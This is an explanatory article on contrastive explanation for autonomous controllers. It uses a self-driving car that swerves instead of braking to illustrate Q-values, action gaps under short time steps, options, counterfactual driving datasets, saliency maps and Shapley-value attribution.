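# Explaining why an autonomous controller chose one action over another, such as swerving instead of braking

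## What is being asked when someone asks why the car swerved?

An autonomous controller is a system that repeatedly turns sensor inputs into actions while its environment responds. Examples include the planner in a self-driving car and the software that steers a warehouse robot. Explaining one of its choices means saying why it took a particular action at a particular moment, usually instead of another action that someone had in mind. This work is part of explainable artificial intelligence, and the branch that studies controllers that learn from reward is called explainable reinforcement learning.

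A controller is harder to explain than a program that labels photographs. It acts many times a second, so what a passenger calls one decision is a series of small ones, here called a maneuver. Its actions also succeed or fail seconds later, so the reason for an action is often what it would lead to.

### A car, an obstacle and two maneuvers

A car is travelling at 20 m/s (72 km/h) with an obstacle 22 m ahead in its lane. The next lane is free, and the car swerves.

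A car that slows at a constant rate *a* from speed *v* needs a distance of v²/2a to stop. At 20 m/s and 8 m/s², that is 25 m, but the obstacle is only 22 m away. If the car brakes, it reaches the obstacle after about 1.6 seconds, still moving at √(20² − 2·8·22) ≈ 6.9 m/s. To swerve clear, it has to move 2 m sideways. With a sideways acceleration of 5 m/s², this takes √(2·2/5) ≈ 0.89 seconds, during which the car travels 17.9 m forward, so it clears the obstacle with about 4 m to spare.

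Braking needs less room than swerving below about 14.3 m/s and more room above it, because braking distance grows with the square of speed and swerving distance only in proportion to it. With the gap fixed at 22 m, braking is enough up to 18.8 m/s and swerving up to 24.6 m/s, so only swerving works at 20 m/s.

The example leaves out reaction delay and the limited grip that a tyre must share between slowing and turning. It also measures time only until the car has moved 2 m across, when the car is still moving sideways at about 4.5 m/s and has yet to straighten up.

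More careful models give broadly the same result. Esquer, Aparicio and colleagues, in *Study of the Application of Steering Support Systems*, simulated a compact car with a brake delay of 0.065 seconds and a gradual build-up of braking force. Below 30 km/h, braking needed less room than steering. Above 60 km/h, steering needed less, even when the car had to move 2 m sideways. Between those speeds, the result depended on how far sideways the car had to move. De Iaco, Smith and Czarnecki (2020), in *Universally Safe Swerve Manoeuvres for Autonomous Driving*, used a vehicle model that, like a real car, has to turn to move sideways. They showed that at high speed, cars that can swerve as well as brake can safely follow one another more closely than cars that can only brake. They too assume that a car never swerves and brakes at once.

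### States, returns and Q-values

Most of the technical vocabulary comes from reinforcement learning, the training of a system by reward, and Kevin Murphy's *Reinforcement Learning* (2024) gives the standard definitions. The *state* is the actual situation, including positions, speeds and road grip. An *observation* is what the sensors deliver, which may be noisy or incomplete. The *policy* is the rule, often a neural network, that maps observations to actions or action probabilities. An explanation has to distinguish state from observation. If the radar reads 22 m when the true gap is 26 m, the car could have stopped, but an account of why it swerved has to start from the 22 m reading.

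A *reward* is a number that scores each step. The *return* is the sum of future rewards, with later ones discounted by a factor γ between 0 and 1:

$$G_t = r_t + \gamma r_{t+1} + \gamma^2 r_{t+2} + \dots$$

The discount factor, γ, sets how far ahead consequences count. *Reinforcement Learning* notes that with steps of 0.1 seconds, γ = 0.95 corresponds to a horizon of about 2 seconds. Suppose the penalty is 100 points for a collision and 5 for leaving the lane. If braking leads to a collision 16 steps later, its return is −100 × 0.95¹⁶ ≈ −44, while swerving incurs the lane penalty immediately and returns −5. If γ is lowered to 0.8, the same collision counts for only about −2.8, so braking into the obstacle scores better than swerving. The road is the same in both cases, so the camera image can't explain why the car behaved differently.

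The *Q-value* of an action is the return the controller can expect if it takes that action now and follows its policy afterwards:

$$Q(s,a) = \mathbb{E}\left[\,G_t \mid s_t = s,\ a_t = a\,\right]$$

The 𝔼 stands for an average over all possible random outcomes. Here "braking" means braking for a single step, after which the policy may still swerve, so a Q-value does not score a whole maneuver.

Some controllers learn their policy from reward or from recordings of human drivers, and may never compute a Q-value. Others are planners, which generate several candidate trajectories (possible future paths), score each one and drive the best. Simpler programs choose by explicit rules. Chen et al. (2023), in *Multi-level decision framework collision avoidance algorithm in emergency scenarios*, simulated a rule-based system in a car going 25 m/s behind another going 16.7 m/s. The gap was 26 m and the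 minimum safe distance for braking was 42.3 m, so the system steered. Anyone who can read that program can find the line that makes this comparison, but a neural network that maps camera pixels to a steering angle has no such line.

### Fact and foil

The answer to "Why did the car swerve?" depends on which alternative the person asking has in mind. Someone who expected the car to carry on wants to hear about the obstacle. Someone who expected it to brake needs to know that 22 m was too short to stop in and that the next lane was free, because the obstacle was just as much a reason to brake as to swerve.

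Philosophers call the event that happened the *fact* and the alternative the *foil*. An answer to "why this rather than that?" is a *contrastive explanation*. Peter Lipton's *Contrastive Explanation* (1990) gives the best-known account. Under his difference condition, an answer to "why P rather than Q?" has to name something that helped cause P and point out that nothing corresponding to it occurred in the events that ended without Q. In this case, the car had room to swerve but not to brake.

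The second half of the rule matters because a good answer has to include something that braking lacked. David Lewis had proposed a looser version, which only asks for a cause of the fact that would not have been a cause of the foil, had the foil occurred. He explained why he once went to Monash University rather than to Oxford by saying that Monash had invited him. Lipton, in *Making a Difference*, objects that Lewis's version would accept this answer even if Oxford had invited him too, when the Monash invitation would no longer explain the choice. Similarly, if the obstacle were 30 m ahead instead of 22, the car would have room either to swerve or to brake. "There was room to swerve" would still pass Lewis's test, because it names a cause of the swerve that would not have caused braking, but it wouldn't explain why the car swerved instead of braking.

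Lipton's rule does not quite fit the car either. It works best when there are two actual cases to compare, such as a patient who fell ill and one who did not. The car swerved once, and the braking never happened. Lipton discusses a similar case, a particle that leaves its straight path because it passes through a field, and admits that his rule has trouble with it because there is no second particle to compare. He suggests adding a claim about how the past would have differed had the foil occurred, but does not develop the idea. He also leaves open what to do when there are several differences. The car's case has two, the short gap and the open lane, and neither is enough alone, since the car could have braked if the gap had been long and could not have swerved if the lane had been blocked.

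Still, there is a strong practical case for asking why one thing happened rather than another. Lipton says that if a car belches black smoke, a complete list of the causes may not help the owner much, because many of them also make the engine run. The owner needs to know why the car is smoking rather than running normally. Similarly, an engineer with a log of everything that fed into a swerve still needs to know why the car swerved rather than braked.

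The computer scientist Tim Miller brought this literature into artificial intelligence. In *Explanation in Artificial Intelligence*, Miller (2017) surveyed more than 250 publications from philosophy, psychology and cognitive science, and complained that most researchers in explainable AI were relying on their own intuitions about what a good explanation is. His first finding was that people ask for contrastive explanations even when they leave the foil unspoken. "Why did Elizabeth open the door?" may be asking why she didn't leave it shut, open the window instead, or let Michael open the door. "Because she was hot" is a good answer to the first question, but it doesn't explain why she opened the door rather than turning on the air conditioning, since being hot is a reason to do either. A system asked "why did you swerve?" must therefore ask for the foil or guess it.

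Miller also found that most programs built to answer "why not?" questions did not give a contrastive explanation. They explained the fact and the foil separately and left the user to find the difference. His later paper, *Contrastive explanation* (Miller, 2021), distinguishes two kinds of contrast. "Why did the car swerve rather than brake?" compares what happened with something imagined. "Why did it swerve today but brake yesterday?" compares two real events, both of which an engineer can look up in the logs. Miller knew of no work in AI on the second kind of question, though Lipton's rule handles that kind best.

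In Miller's account, the philosophers Van Bouwel and Weber deny that every why-question has a foil. Some people, in their view, simply want to know how an event came about, and so need the unbroken chain of causes. A crash investigator might well be one of them.

The fact must be specified as well as the foil. In *BXRL*, Rachum, Amitai and colleagues (2026) pooled three surveys of explainable reinforcement learning and sorted the papers by what they explain, counting 105 on single actions, 11 on whole trajectories and 192 on the policy in general. They argue that none of these fits a recurring pattern, such as a fleet of robotaxis that brakes too hard near cyclists, because an explanation of one incident may depend on details specific to it. The swerve is a single event, and an explanation of it need not hold for the next one.

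### Four questions in one

Even when the fact and foil are settled, someone who asks "why?" may want any of four different things. The controller in the table brakes whenever it calculates that it can stop in time.

| Question | Answer in the example | What it takes to find out |
|---|---|---|
| Which inputs mattered? | The measured distance, the car's speed and the view of the next lane | Tracing or testing how the controller's output depends on its inputs |
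| What did the controller expect? | A collision at 6.9 m/s after braking, none after swerving | Reading or estimating the consequences it computed |
| What change of input would have flipped the choice? | A distance reading above 25 m, or a truck in the next lane | Running the controller on altered inputs |
| What would have happened otherwise? | The car would have hit the obstacle at 6.9 m/s | A model of the road, the car and the other traffic on that occasion |

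"Expect" is shorthand here for a number or a predicted path that the controller computes, and implies nothing about a mind.

In the example all four answers fit together, which is one reason people confuse the questions. They stop fitting together when the controller is wrong about something. Suppose the tyres could really have slowed the car at 10 m/s², but the controller used a value of 8. Braking would then have stopped the car in 20 m, 2 m short of the obstacle. The controller still swerved because it predicted a collision, even though braking would have avoided one. A lawyer arguing about whether the swerve was necessary needs to know what would have happened on the real road, while an engineer looking for the fault needs to know what the controller predicted.

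Attribution methods, which score inputs, return a list of the inputs that mattered, but such a list also doesn't show what would have changed the choice. The distance reading mattered a great deal, yet the car would still swerve if the reading were 20 m or 24 m instead of 22 m.

The word "counterfactual" also causes confusion, since writers use it both for changed causes and for changed outcomes. Miller keeps it for the case in which a cause is absent, and uses "foil" for the outcome that somebody expected instead. It is safer to specify either a counterfactual input, meaning a changed observation or state for which the controller would have acted differently, or a counterfactual outcome, meaning what would have happened on this occasion had it acted differently. Finding a counterfactual input takes only a copy of the controller and inputs to test it on, while finding a counterfactual outcome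 requires rerunning events with the different action.

### Faithful, plausible and justified

Suppose the car's screen displays "Swerving: not enough room to brake." This explanation is short and contrasts swerving with braking, and the arithmetic confirms that the car didn't have enough room to brake. But that may not be why the controller chose to swerve.

Jacovi and Goldberg (2020), in *Towards Faithfully Interpretable NLP Systems*, draw a distinction about language software that also applies directly to autonomous controllers. An explanation is *plausible* if people find it convincing and *faithful* if it accurately reflects the process that produced the decision. It can easily be one without the other. For example, they describe a separate text generator that learns from explanations people have written and then comments on another model's decisions. Such a generator could produce the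 sentence on the car's screen without any access to what the controller computed. The danger is greatest when someone acts on the explanation as if it were faithful, as in their example of a judge who reads a prediction that a defendant will reoffend, along with a convincing but false account of how the software reached it.

Asking people to rate explanations doesn't test whether the explanations are faithful to the model, because anyone who could judge that by looking would already understand the model and wouldn't need the explanation. Measuring whether explanations help people do a task is no better a test. Jacovi and Goldberg imagine a system that highlights random meaningful words when its answer is right and random punctuation when its answer is wrong. Users would soon learn to trust the answers with highlighted words and would make better decisions, even though the highlights have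 nothing to do with how the system works.

Better tests compare the explanation with the model itself. Jacovi and Goldberg found three assumptions behind the tests in use, and each has a counterpart on the road:

- Models that always decide alike reason alike. If the explanation is a rule, such as "swerve when the gap is shorter than the braking distance and the next lane is free", one can run the rule on logged situations and count how often it matches the controller.
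- Similar decisions on similar inputs have similar reasons. An explanation that changes completely between a gap of 22.0 m and one of 22.1 m, while the car does the same thing, is suspect.
- Some inputs matter more than others, and each contributes independently. Erasing the inputs that the explanation ranks highest should then change the decision.

Jacovi and Goldberg do not endorse all of these assumptions, and the last is doubtful even in this small example. The free lane counts in favor of swerving only because the gap is short, so the two contributions are not independent. All three assumptions are also better for showing that an explanation is unfaithful than for showing that it is faithful, since a single bad case can disprove faithfulness but no practical number of good cases can prove it. Because any explanation simplifies, Jacovi and Goldberg expect every method to fail somewhere.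 They recommend asking how faithful an explanation is, and for which inputs, instead of whether it is faithful. *Reliable and Responsible Foundation Models* (2026), a survey of large AI models, still divides the evaluation of explanations into the same two criteria, plausibility and faithfulness.

A *justification* gives reasons why a decision was good, and as Miller points out, it need not describe how the system reached that decision. For example, "Braking would have ended in a collision and swerving did not" justifies the swerve. In the system that Chen et al. simulated, the explanation is that the program compared 26 m with 42.3 m. Whether 42.3 m was a sensible threshold is a question of justification.

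A justification and an explanation are easy to confuse when the car does the right thing. Miller allows that when the aim is to win a user's trust, persuading the user that a decision was correct could sometimes matter more than conveying its true cause, as it may for a nervous passenger. But if the controller had swerved because it mistook a shadow on the right for a second obstacle, the justification would be just as good, and an engineer who took it for the explanation would leave the fault in the car.

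## Over what stretch of time should the two actions be compared?

The question "Why did the car swerve instead of braking?" doesn't specify how long the car would have braked. A passenger who asks it probably imagines braking to a stop. The Q-value for braking, however, covers braking for only one step (0.05 seconds if the controller issues 20 commands a second) and then following the policy, which in this case swerves. Comparing the two Q-values therefore compares swerving now with swerving one step later.

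### One step of braking does almost no harm

Suppose the car brakes for τ seconds and then swerves. It covers 20τ − 4τ² metres while braking, then needs another 0.89 seconds at its new speed of 20 − 8τ m/s to move 2 m sideways. After seven steps of braking (0.35 seconds), the total is 6.5 + 15.4 = 21.9 m, just short of the obstacle at 22 m. After eight steps, it is 22.4 m, which is too far.

The returns below use the same penalties as before, 100 points for a collision and 5 for leaving the lane, plus 0.2 points for each step of hard braking. Without the braking penalty, braking for one step would score slightly better than swerving at once, because it postpones the lane penalty. The discount factor of 0.95 per 0.1 seconds becomes √0.95 ≈ 0.975 per step.

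| Braking before the swerve | Result | Return |
|---|---|---|
| None | Clears the obstacle with 4.1 m to spare | −5.00 |
| 1 step (0.05 s) | Clears it with 3.5 m to spare | −5.07 |
| 7 steps (0.35 s) | Clears it with 0.1 m to spare | −5.48 |
| 8 steps (0.40 s) | Clips it at 16.8 m/s | about −58 |
| Brakes throughout, no swerve | Hits it at 6.9 m/s | about −48 |

Braking for one step loses 0.07 points, while braking throughout loses about 43. The loss doesn't grow steadily with braking time. Braking for 0.4 seconds and then swerving scores worst, because the car stops slowing down and reaches the obstacle sooner. On a real car, the one-step foil might not count as braking. The brakes in Esquer and colleagues' simulation took 0.065 seconds to respond, which is longer than the step.

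### Why the gap shrinks with the time step

The problem is general. Baird (1993), in *Advantage Updating*, pointed out that one wrong action in a long sequence of good ones seldom changes the return much, and that its effect shrinks as the time steps get shorter. In the limit of continuous time, Q-values contain no information about which action is best.

Tallec, Blier and Ollivier (2019), in *Making Deep Q-learning Methods Robust to Time Discretization*, gave a formal proof. Let δt be the length of a step, V(s) the return expected from state s if the controller just follows its policy, and F(s,a) the rate at which action a changes the state. Then

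$$Q(s,a) = r(s,a)\,\delta t + \gamma^{\delta t}\, V(s'), \qquad s' \approx s + F(s,a)\,\delta t$$

The action affects only the reward collected during the step and the state s′ at the end of it. Both effects are proportional to δt, so the difference between two actions is too:

$$Q(s,a_1) - Q(s,a_2) \approx \delta t\,\big[\,r(s,a_1) - r(s,a_2) + \nabla V(s)\cdot\big(F(s,a_1) - F(s,a_2)\big)\big]$$

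Here ∇V measures how fast V changes as the state changes. In the example, the danger on the road stays the same, but the gap between swerving and braking shrinks from 0.15 points with 0.1-second steps to 0.07 with 0.05-second steps and 0.04 with 0.025-second steps.

This undermines any explanation that rests on the size of the gap. A reader who sees the two Q-values charted as bars of almost equal height could easily conclude that the controller had nearly chosen to brake. The wrong bar may also be the taller one, because a neural network only approximates Q-values and its error can exceed the gap. In *Advantage Updating Applied to a Differential Game*, Harmon, Baird and Klopf trained controllers for a simulated missile chasing a plane and cut the time step from 0.05 to 0.00005. As the steps shrank, the errors grew for Q-learning, the standard method of learning Q-values. In a longer run,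 it failed to find a policy better than the random one it started with.

Baird's remedy was to divide the gap by the length of the step:

$$A(s,a) = \frac{Q(s,a) - V(s)}{\delta t}$$

Tallec and colleagues proved that this rescaled *advantage* approaches a limit that still depends on the action. For braking in the example, it is about −1.5 points per second at all three step lengths. It is therefore a better number to learn and display, but it still describes only the first instant of braking. At 1.5 points per second, braking for 1.6 seconds would lose 2.4 points, but it actually loses about 43.

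The proof assumes that V changes smoothly with the state. Tallec and colleagues note that this assumption fails at the boundary between two regimes, such as the line between positions from which a pendulum can swing straight up and those from which it must first rock back and forth. The car reaches such a boundary after seven steps of braking, when one more step would lose over 60 points. A one-step comparison is therefore very informative at the last moment when the car can still escape, but the car swerved 0.35 seconds earlier.

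Comparing the full distributions of possible returns instead of their averages doesn't solve the problem. Wiltzer, Bellemare and colleagues (2024) showed in *Action Gaps and Advantages in Continuous-Time Distributional Reinforcement Learning* that the distributions for different actions also converge as the steps shrink, though more slowly than the averages. In the cases they analyzed, the distance between distributions falls with the square root of the step length, so making the steps 100 times shorter brings the distributions about 10 times closer, compared with about 100 times for the averages.

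### Giving the foil a duration

The simplest fix is to hold the foil for a fixed time. Wiltzer and colleagues define this as the controller taking action *a* for *h* seconds whatever happens, then returning to its policy. Someone still has to choose *h*, and in the example, choosing 0.35 or 0.40 seconds determines whether the foil ends in a crash.

How long one watches afterwards also matters. *Explaining Reinforcement Learning Agents Through Counterfactual Action Outcomes* (Amitai, Septon and Amir, 2023) presents COViz, a tool that shows two simulated futures side by side in a highway driving game. It forces one alternative action, normally the controller's second choice, then hands control back to the policy and follows the car for seven steps. With fewer steps, the difference has no time to appear, and with more, the outcome depends increasingly on later situations rather than the one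 being explained. At 20 steps a second, seven steps would end more than a second before the braking car reached the obstacle.

Another approach defines the foil as a maneuver with its own stopping rule. *Between MDPs and semi-MDPs* (Sutton, Precup and Singh, 1999) introduced the standard tool for this, called an *option*. An option consists of a set of states in which it can start, a policy to follow, and a probability of stopping in each state. "Brake to a stop" could start whenever the car is moving, apply full brakes while staying in lane, and end when the car has stopped or hit something. A single action is an option that always ends after one step.

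An option also has a Q-value, which is the expected return from following the option to its end and then following the usual policy. It is about −48 for "brake to a stop" and −5 for the swerve, and this gap of 43 points no longer vanishes as the time steps get shorter. However, somebody has to define the maneuver, and the controller may contain nothing that corresponds to it.

The comparison also depends on whether the controller may abandon an option partway through. Sutton and colleagues show that a controller can do better than planned by interrupting an option during execution. If the braking car may do this, it will brake for up to seven steps, then swerve and avoid the collision. This foil suits someone who asks whether the car could have waited before leaving its lane, while the uninterrupted version is needed to explain whether braking alone would have been enough.

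Sometimes the fact and the foil are the same maneuver at different times. *Counterfactual VLA* (2025) describes a driving model that writes text about the scene and revises its own plan. In one night-time scene, the model first planned a lane change to the left at 2.8 seconds, then described this as premature and recommended staying in lane longer. Naming the maneuver would not distinguish these plans, because both contain the same lane change.

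The foil can also be an entire policy. van der Waa, van Diggelen and colleagues (2018), in *Contrastive explanations for reinforcement learning in terms of expected consequences*, worked with a simulated agent that crosses a grid while avoiding traps and a monster. A user might ask why it goes up and then right instead of going right until it meets a wall and then up. Their method adds a bonus Q_I for the actions in the question to the Q-values Q_t that the agent has learned:

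$$Q_f(s,a) = Q_t(s,a) + Q_I(s,a)$$

The rewards used to calculate the bonus are weighted by exp(−(d/σ)²), where *d* is the distance from the state in question, so the foil gradually returns to the learned policy. The parameter σ takes the place of the duration. The method then simulates both policies and reports the consequences that differ. It needs a model of how the world responds and a sensible measure of distance between states.

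The bonus only makes the requested actions more attractive, so the agent can still do something else if that brings more reward. Van der Waa and colleagues consider this an advantage because the foil shows how the agent would behave with that preference. For the car, though, a bonus too weak to outweigh the collision would produce a foil that brakes briefly and then swerves. In a pilot survey of 82 people, participants preferred explanations of the agent's strategy to explanations of single actions, although the best next move in this grid was usually obvious.

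### BranchDrive: maneuvers held for 2.5 seconds

Most driving datasets record what the driver did and what followed, but not what would have followed from a different maneuver. *BranchDrive* (Khanzada, Sridhar and Kwon, 2026) simulates those other outcomes in the CARLA driving simulator. An expert program with full access to the simulator first drives a route. The researchers then rerun the route twelve times, each time forcing a different policy from a chosen moment just before the expert makes a safety-relevant maneuver. The strengths below are fractions of full throttle, brake or steering.

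| Forced policy | Strengths | Steering | Throttle and brake |
|---|---|---|---|
| Accelerate | 0.30, 0.50, 0.80 | Straight ahead | At least the set throttle, no brake |
| Brake | 0.30, 0.50, 1.00 | Chosen by the expert as the scene unfolds | No throttle, at least the set brake |
| Steer left | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | Fixed at the set strength | Copied from the original drive |
| Steer right | 0.05, 0.10, 0.15 | Fixed at the set strength | Copied from the original drive |

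Each policy runs for 2.5 seconds (50 steps of 0.05 seconds), and then the expert takes over again. The researchers found 2,467 decision points and kept 606. They discarded the rest mostly because the simulator had not applied the controls exactly as specified or some of the twelve runs were missing. Each remaining decision point has 13 futures, the twelve runs plus the original drive, for a total of 7,878.

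They then trained models to predict these futures. A model that received both the recent driving history and the forced policy predicted the car's path over the 2.5 seconds with an average error of 2.2 m. The error was 4.9 m with only the policy and 4.2 m with only the history. The combined model also picked the best of the 13 futures, scored on distance from others, progress and comfort, in 39% of test scenes. Always keeping the expert's own maneuver picked the best future in 13%.

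An error of 2.2 m is still large for explaining a close call. In the running example the car has to move only 2 m sideways, so a prediction with that error could not reliably show whether it would avoid a crash. Khanzada and colleagues had a similar problem when they tried to avoid choosing maneuvers that passed too close to another road user. Their safety margin had to be 7.5 m to cover the model's errors, and it ruled out every alternative to the expert's maneuver in all 88 scenes they checked.

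The fixed duration suits some maneuvers better than others. Braking for 2.5 seconds is long enough to reveal the collision at 1.6 seconds. But the swerve takes only 0.89 seconds to move the car 2 m to the side, and turning equally hard for 2.5 seconds would move it about 15 m. A fair comparison would let each maneuver end once it had achieved its purpose, as an option does. Khanzada and colleagues acknowledge that 2.5 seconds may also be too short for the benefits of some actions to appear. Their models predict outcomes only until the forced policy ends. Later outcomes would depend partly on the expert, which uses information about the scene that an ordinary controller doesn't have.

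### Habits and single choices

A passenger asks about one swerve, but a fleet operator may want to know why its cars keep swerving when they could brake. Existing research offers little help with either question if a swerve is treated as a maneuver rather than a single command. Among the papers Rachum and colleagues counted, only 11 explain trajectories.

Their proposal, behavior-explainable reinforcement learning (BXRL), makes the habit itself the thing to explain. They define a *behavior measure* as any function that takes a policy and returns a number:

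$$m: \Pi \to \mathbb{R}$$

Π is the set of possible policies, and a higher number means that the policy shows the behavior more strongly. For tailgating, the number is the average probability that the policy does *not* slow down, taken over a fixed set of observations in which the car is close behind another. Some faults appear only when the policy is judged as a whole. If a music service plays the same song in answer to 10% of all requests, there may be nothing wrong with any one of those choices.

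A measure can also be contrastive. To ask why the controller swerves rather than brakes given observation *o*, one can use

$$m(\pi) = \pi(\text{swerve} \mid o) - \pi(\text{brake} \mid o)$$

and ask why this number is high. To ask why it swerves in one situation but not in another, one subtracts the probabilities of swerving given the two observations. Neither calculation requires a rollout, meaning a simulated continuation of the drive, because the measure depends only on the policy's action probabilities and not on what the actions lead to.

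These measures do not depend on consequences, so they do not shrink along with the gaps between Q-values. But we still can't infer much about a maneuver from a probability for one step. If a policy chooses between braking and swerving by a new coin toss 20 times a second, it will brake for eight steps in a row only about 0.4% of the time. Tallec and colleagues proved that such random choices average out as the steps get shorter, so the car would follow a blend of the two maneuvers instead of carrying out either one.

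Rachum and colleagues recognize the difficulty in their example of overtaking, which involves moving left, speeding up and moving back. One policy may pull out 20 m behind the car ahead and another 10 m behind it. A measure taken only at the 20 m point would give the second policy a low score, although it overtakes just as often. They suggest building such behaviors out of options.

They describe how three existing explanation methods could be adapted, but do not implement any. One traces a behavior to the training experiences that strengthened it, another divides credit for the behavior among the inputs, and the third searches for the smallest policy change that would weaken the behavior. They also provide a highway simulator and a sample target for future methods. The target is a measure built from six situations in which the car steered or accelerated into a crash within two steps.

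## Which sensor inputs drove the action?

One way to answer this question is with an *attribution*, which scores each input by how much it contributed to something the controller computed. If the controller uses a camera, the inputs are pixels, and engineers usually draw the scores over the image as a heat map called a *saliency map*. If it uses a list of measurements, the inputs may be a distance, a speed and whether the next lane is free. In either case, someone has to choose which output to explain. For example, an attribution for the controller's score for swerving can highlight different inputs than an attribution for that score minus the score for braking.

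### Gradients

The simplest attribution measures how sensitive an output *f* is to a small change in each input *xᵢ*:

$$\text{saliency}_i = \left|\frac{\partial f(x)}{\partial x_i}\right|$$

One backward pass through a neural network gives all these derivatives at once, so the map is cheap. But it describes only the effect of small changes. Suppose the probability of swerving depends on the measured distance *d* like this:

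$$P(\text{swerve}) = \frac{1}{1 + e^{-2(25 - d)}}$$

The probability is 99.8% at 22 m but would be only 0.2% at 28 m, so distance strongly affects it. The gradient at 22 m is only about −0.005 per metre, which can make distance look unimportant. It is this small because the controller is so far past its threshold that another metre would barely change the probability.

Later methods avoid this by adding up the gradient along a path from a baseline input to the actual one. From 28 m to 22 m, the sum is 0.995, the full change in probability. But the result depends on the baseline, and starting from 23 m would give distance almost no credit.

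### Blurring part of the picture

Greydanus et al. (2018), in *Visualizing and Understanding Atari Agents*, made larger changes instead. They studied neural networks that play Atari video games, and hid a small part of the screen at a time to see how much the network's output changed. To do this, they blended the frame *I* with a blurred copy *A(I)*:

$$I' = I \odot (1 - M) + A(I) \odot M$$

The mask *M* is strongest at the chosen point and fades out over a few pixels, and ⊙ means multiplying pixel by pixel. Greydanus et al. interpret the blur as adding uncertainty about position. A blurred car still appears as a smudge, but the network no longer receives its exact position.

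They then ran the network on both frames and compared the scores *z* it gave to each action, before it converted them into probabilities:

$$S = \tfrac{1}{2}\sum_a \big(z_a(I) - z_a(I')\big)^2$$

Repeating this at points across the frame produces the map. The networks also estimated expected return, so the researchers drew a second map for that estimate, in red beside the blue map for the policy. Greydanus et al. used the maps to find agents that earned high rewards "for the 'wrong reasons'" and to look for the causes of bad decisions.

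The formula adds up the changes in every action's score, so a region can light up without having much to do with the action taken. Gupta, Puri and colleagues (2020), in *Explain Your Move*, addressed this with a method called SARFA (specific and relevant feature attribution), which they tested on chess, Go and Atari. SARFA converts the Q-values into shares that add up to 1 and combines two quantities. One is ΔP, the fall in the chosen action's share when a feature is disturbed. The other is *K*, which shrinks when the disturbance also reshuffles the remaining actions among themselves:

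$$K = \frac{1}{1 + D_{KL}}, \qquad \text{SARFA} = \frac{2K\,\Delta P}{K + \Delta P}$$

*D*_KL is a standard measure of how far the shares of the other actions have moved relative to one another. The combined score is a harmonic mean, so it is high only if both parts are high.

### Attributing the difference between two scores

Suppose the obstacle is a stopped van with its hazard lights flashing, and the controller scores three actions. Blurring the hazard lights lowers the scores for both braking and swerving, while blurring the free lane changes only the score for swerving.

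| | Nothing blurred | Hazard lights blurred | Free lane blurred |
|---|---|---|---|
| Score for carrying on | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| Score for braking | 4 | 0 | 4 |
| Score for swerving | 6 | 2 | 3 |
| Saliency, Greydanus et al. | | 16 | 4.5 |
| Saliency, SARFA | | 0.15 | 0.76 |
| Swerve score minus brake score | 2 | 2 | −1 |

The older map is brightest at the hazard lights. SARFA reverses the order but still gives the lights some credit, because it compares swerving with all the other actions together, and the lights are a good reason not to carry on. A passenger who asks why the car didn't brake already knows that it had to do something. To answer that passenger, one can subtract the two scores first and attribute the difference:

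$$d(x) = f_{\text{swerve}}(x) - f_{\text{brake}}(x)$$

The hazard lights add 4 to both scores, so they don't change *d*. Without the view of the free lane, *d* falls from 2 to −1 and the car brakes. If the controller turns its scores into probabilities with a softmax, as is usual, *d* is also the logarithm of the odds of swerving over braking. A difference of 2 means swerving is e² ≈ 7.4 times as likely as braking, with or without the lights.

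Subtraction is especially useful for controllers that choose by Q-value. Huber, Limmer and André (2021), in *Benchmarking Perturbation-based Saliency Maps for Explaining Atari Agents*, point out that each output of such a network combines the value of the current state with that of the action. An obstacle 22 m ahead lowers the Q-value of everything the car might do. A map of the swerve's Q-value alone will therefore highlight whatever makes the situation dangerous, but in the difference, the value of the state cancels:

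$$Q(s,\text{swerve}) - Q(s,\text{brake}) = \big[Q(s,\text{swerve}) - V(s)\big] - \big[Q(s,\text{brake}) - V(s)\big]$$

Subtracting the attributions for two actions gives the same result as attributing the difference between their scores, *d*, if the attributions are signed gradients, but not if they are squared changes. Suppose a region adds 3 to the swerve score and takes 3 from the brake score. Its saliency, half the squared change, is 4.5 for each action, so subtracting the maps leaves zero. Yet the region changes *d* by 6 and may be the main reason the car swerved.

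The scores should also cover whole maneuvers, such as swerving or braking to a stop, because the Q-values for a single step of each are so close that attributing their difference to sensor inputs could easily reflect little more than errors in the network.

### Shapley values

Hiding one input at a time gives odd results when inputs matter in combination, as the short gap and the free lane do. Suppose an engineer can find out what the difference *d* would be if the controller knew only some of its inputs:

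| What the controller knows | Swerve score minus brake score |
|---|---|
| Neither input | −1 |
| Obstacle range only | +1 |
| Free adjacent lane only | −1 |
| Both | +5 |

Knowing both inputs rather than neither raises *d* by 6. From there, hiding only the range lowers *d* by 6 and hiding only the lane lowers it by 4, for a total of 10. This total is 4 too high because each removal also takes away the benefit of having both inputs together, so that benefit is counted twice.

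*Shapley values*, which the mathematician Lloyd Shapley introduced in 1953 to divide the proceeds of a cooperative game, avoid this double counting. They reveal the inputs one by one, record how much each adds when it arrives, and average over every possible order:

- If the range comes first, it adds 2 (from −1 to +1), and the lane then adds 4 (from +1 to +5).
- If the lane comes first, it adds nothing (−1 to −1), and the range then adds 6 (from −1 to +5).

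The range therefore gets (2 + 6)/2 = 4 and the lane gets (4 + 0)/2 = 2. The general formula, for a set *F* of *n* inputs and a value function *v* that gives the output when only the inputs in *C* are known, is

$$\phi_i = \sum_{C \subseteq F \setminus \{i\}} \frac{|C|!\,(n - |C| - 1)!}{n!}\,\big[v(C \cup \{i\}) - v(C)\big]$$

Shapley proved that this is the only way to divide the credit that meets four conditions. The credits add up to the total change, which is 6 here. Two inputs with the same effect in every combination get equal credit. An input with no effect in any combination gets zero, as the hazard lights would here if they always raised the swerve and brake scores equally. The method is also linear, so one can attribute the swerve and brake scores separately and then subtract the results.

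The two Shapley values don't show how the inputs interact. A second controller, for which the range always adds 4 and the lane always adds 2, would also have Shapley values of 4 and 2. But given only the input that the lane is free, its difference would be +1 and it would swerve, whereas the first controller would brake. To see that the free lane counts only when the gap is short, an engineer has to look at the table of combinations, which doubles in size with each input and has more than a million rows for 20 inputs.

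### Behavior, outcomes and predictions

To fill in such a table for a real controller, one has to decide what it means to withhold an input from the controller and which output to record. Researchers had been running SHAP, a software package for estimating Shapley values, on policies and value functions without settling either question. In *Explaining Reinforcement Learning with Shapley Values*, Beechey, Smith and Şimşek (2023) judged these earlier uses "incorrect or incomplete".

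Their main objection concerns value functions. In one example, an agent in a small grid always goes north, which is the best action. Its expected return is 8 from the lower row and 9 from the upper. An observer who doesn't know which row the agent is in would predict 8.5. Learning that it is in the lower row reduces the prediction by 0.5, so the vertical coordinate gets a Shapley value of −0.5. But the agent would go north and collect the same return whether or not it knew its position, so the score explains the observer's prediction but not the agent's behavior or how well it did.

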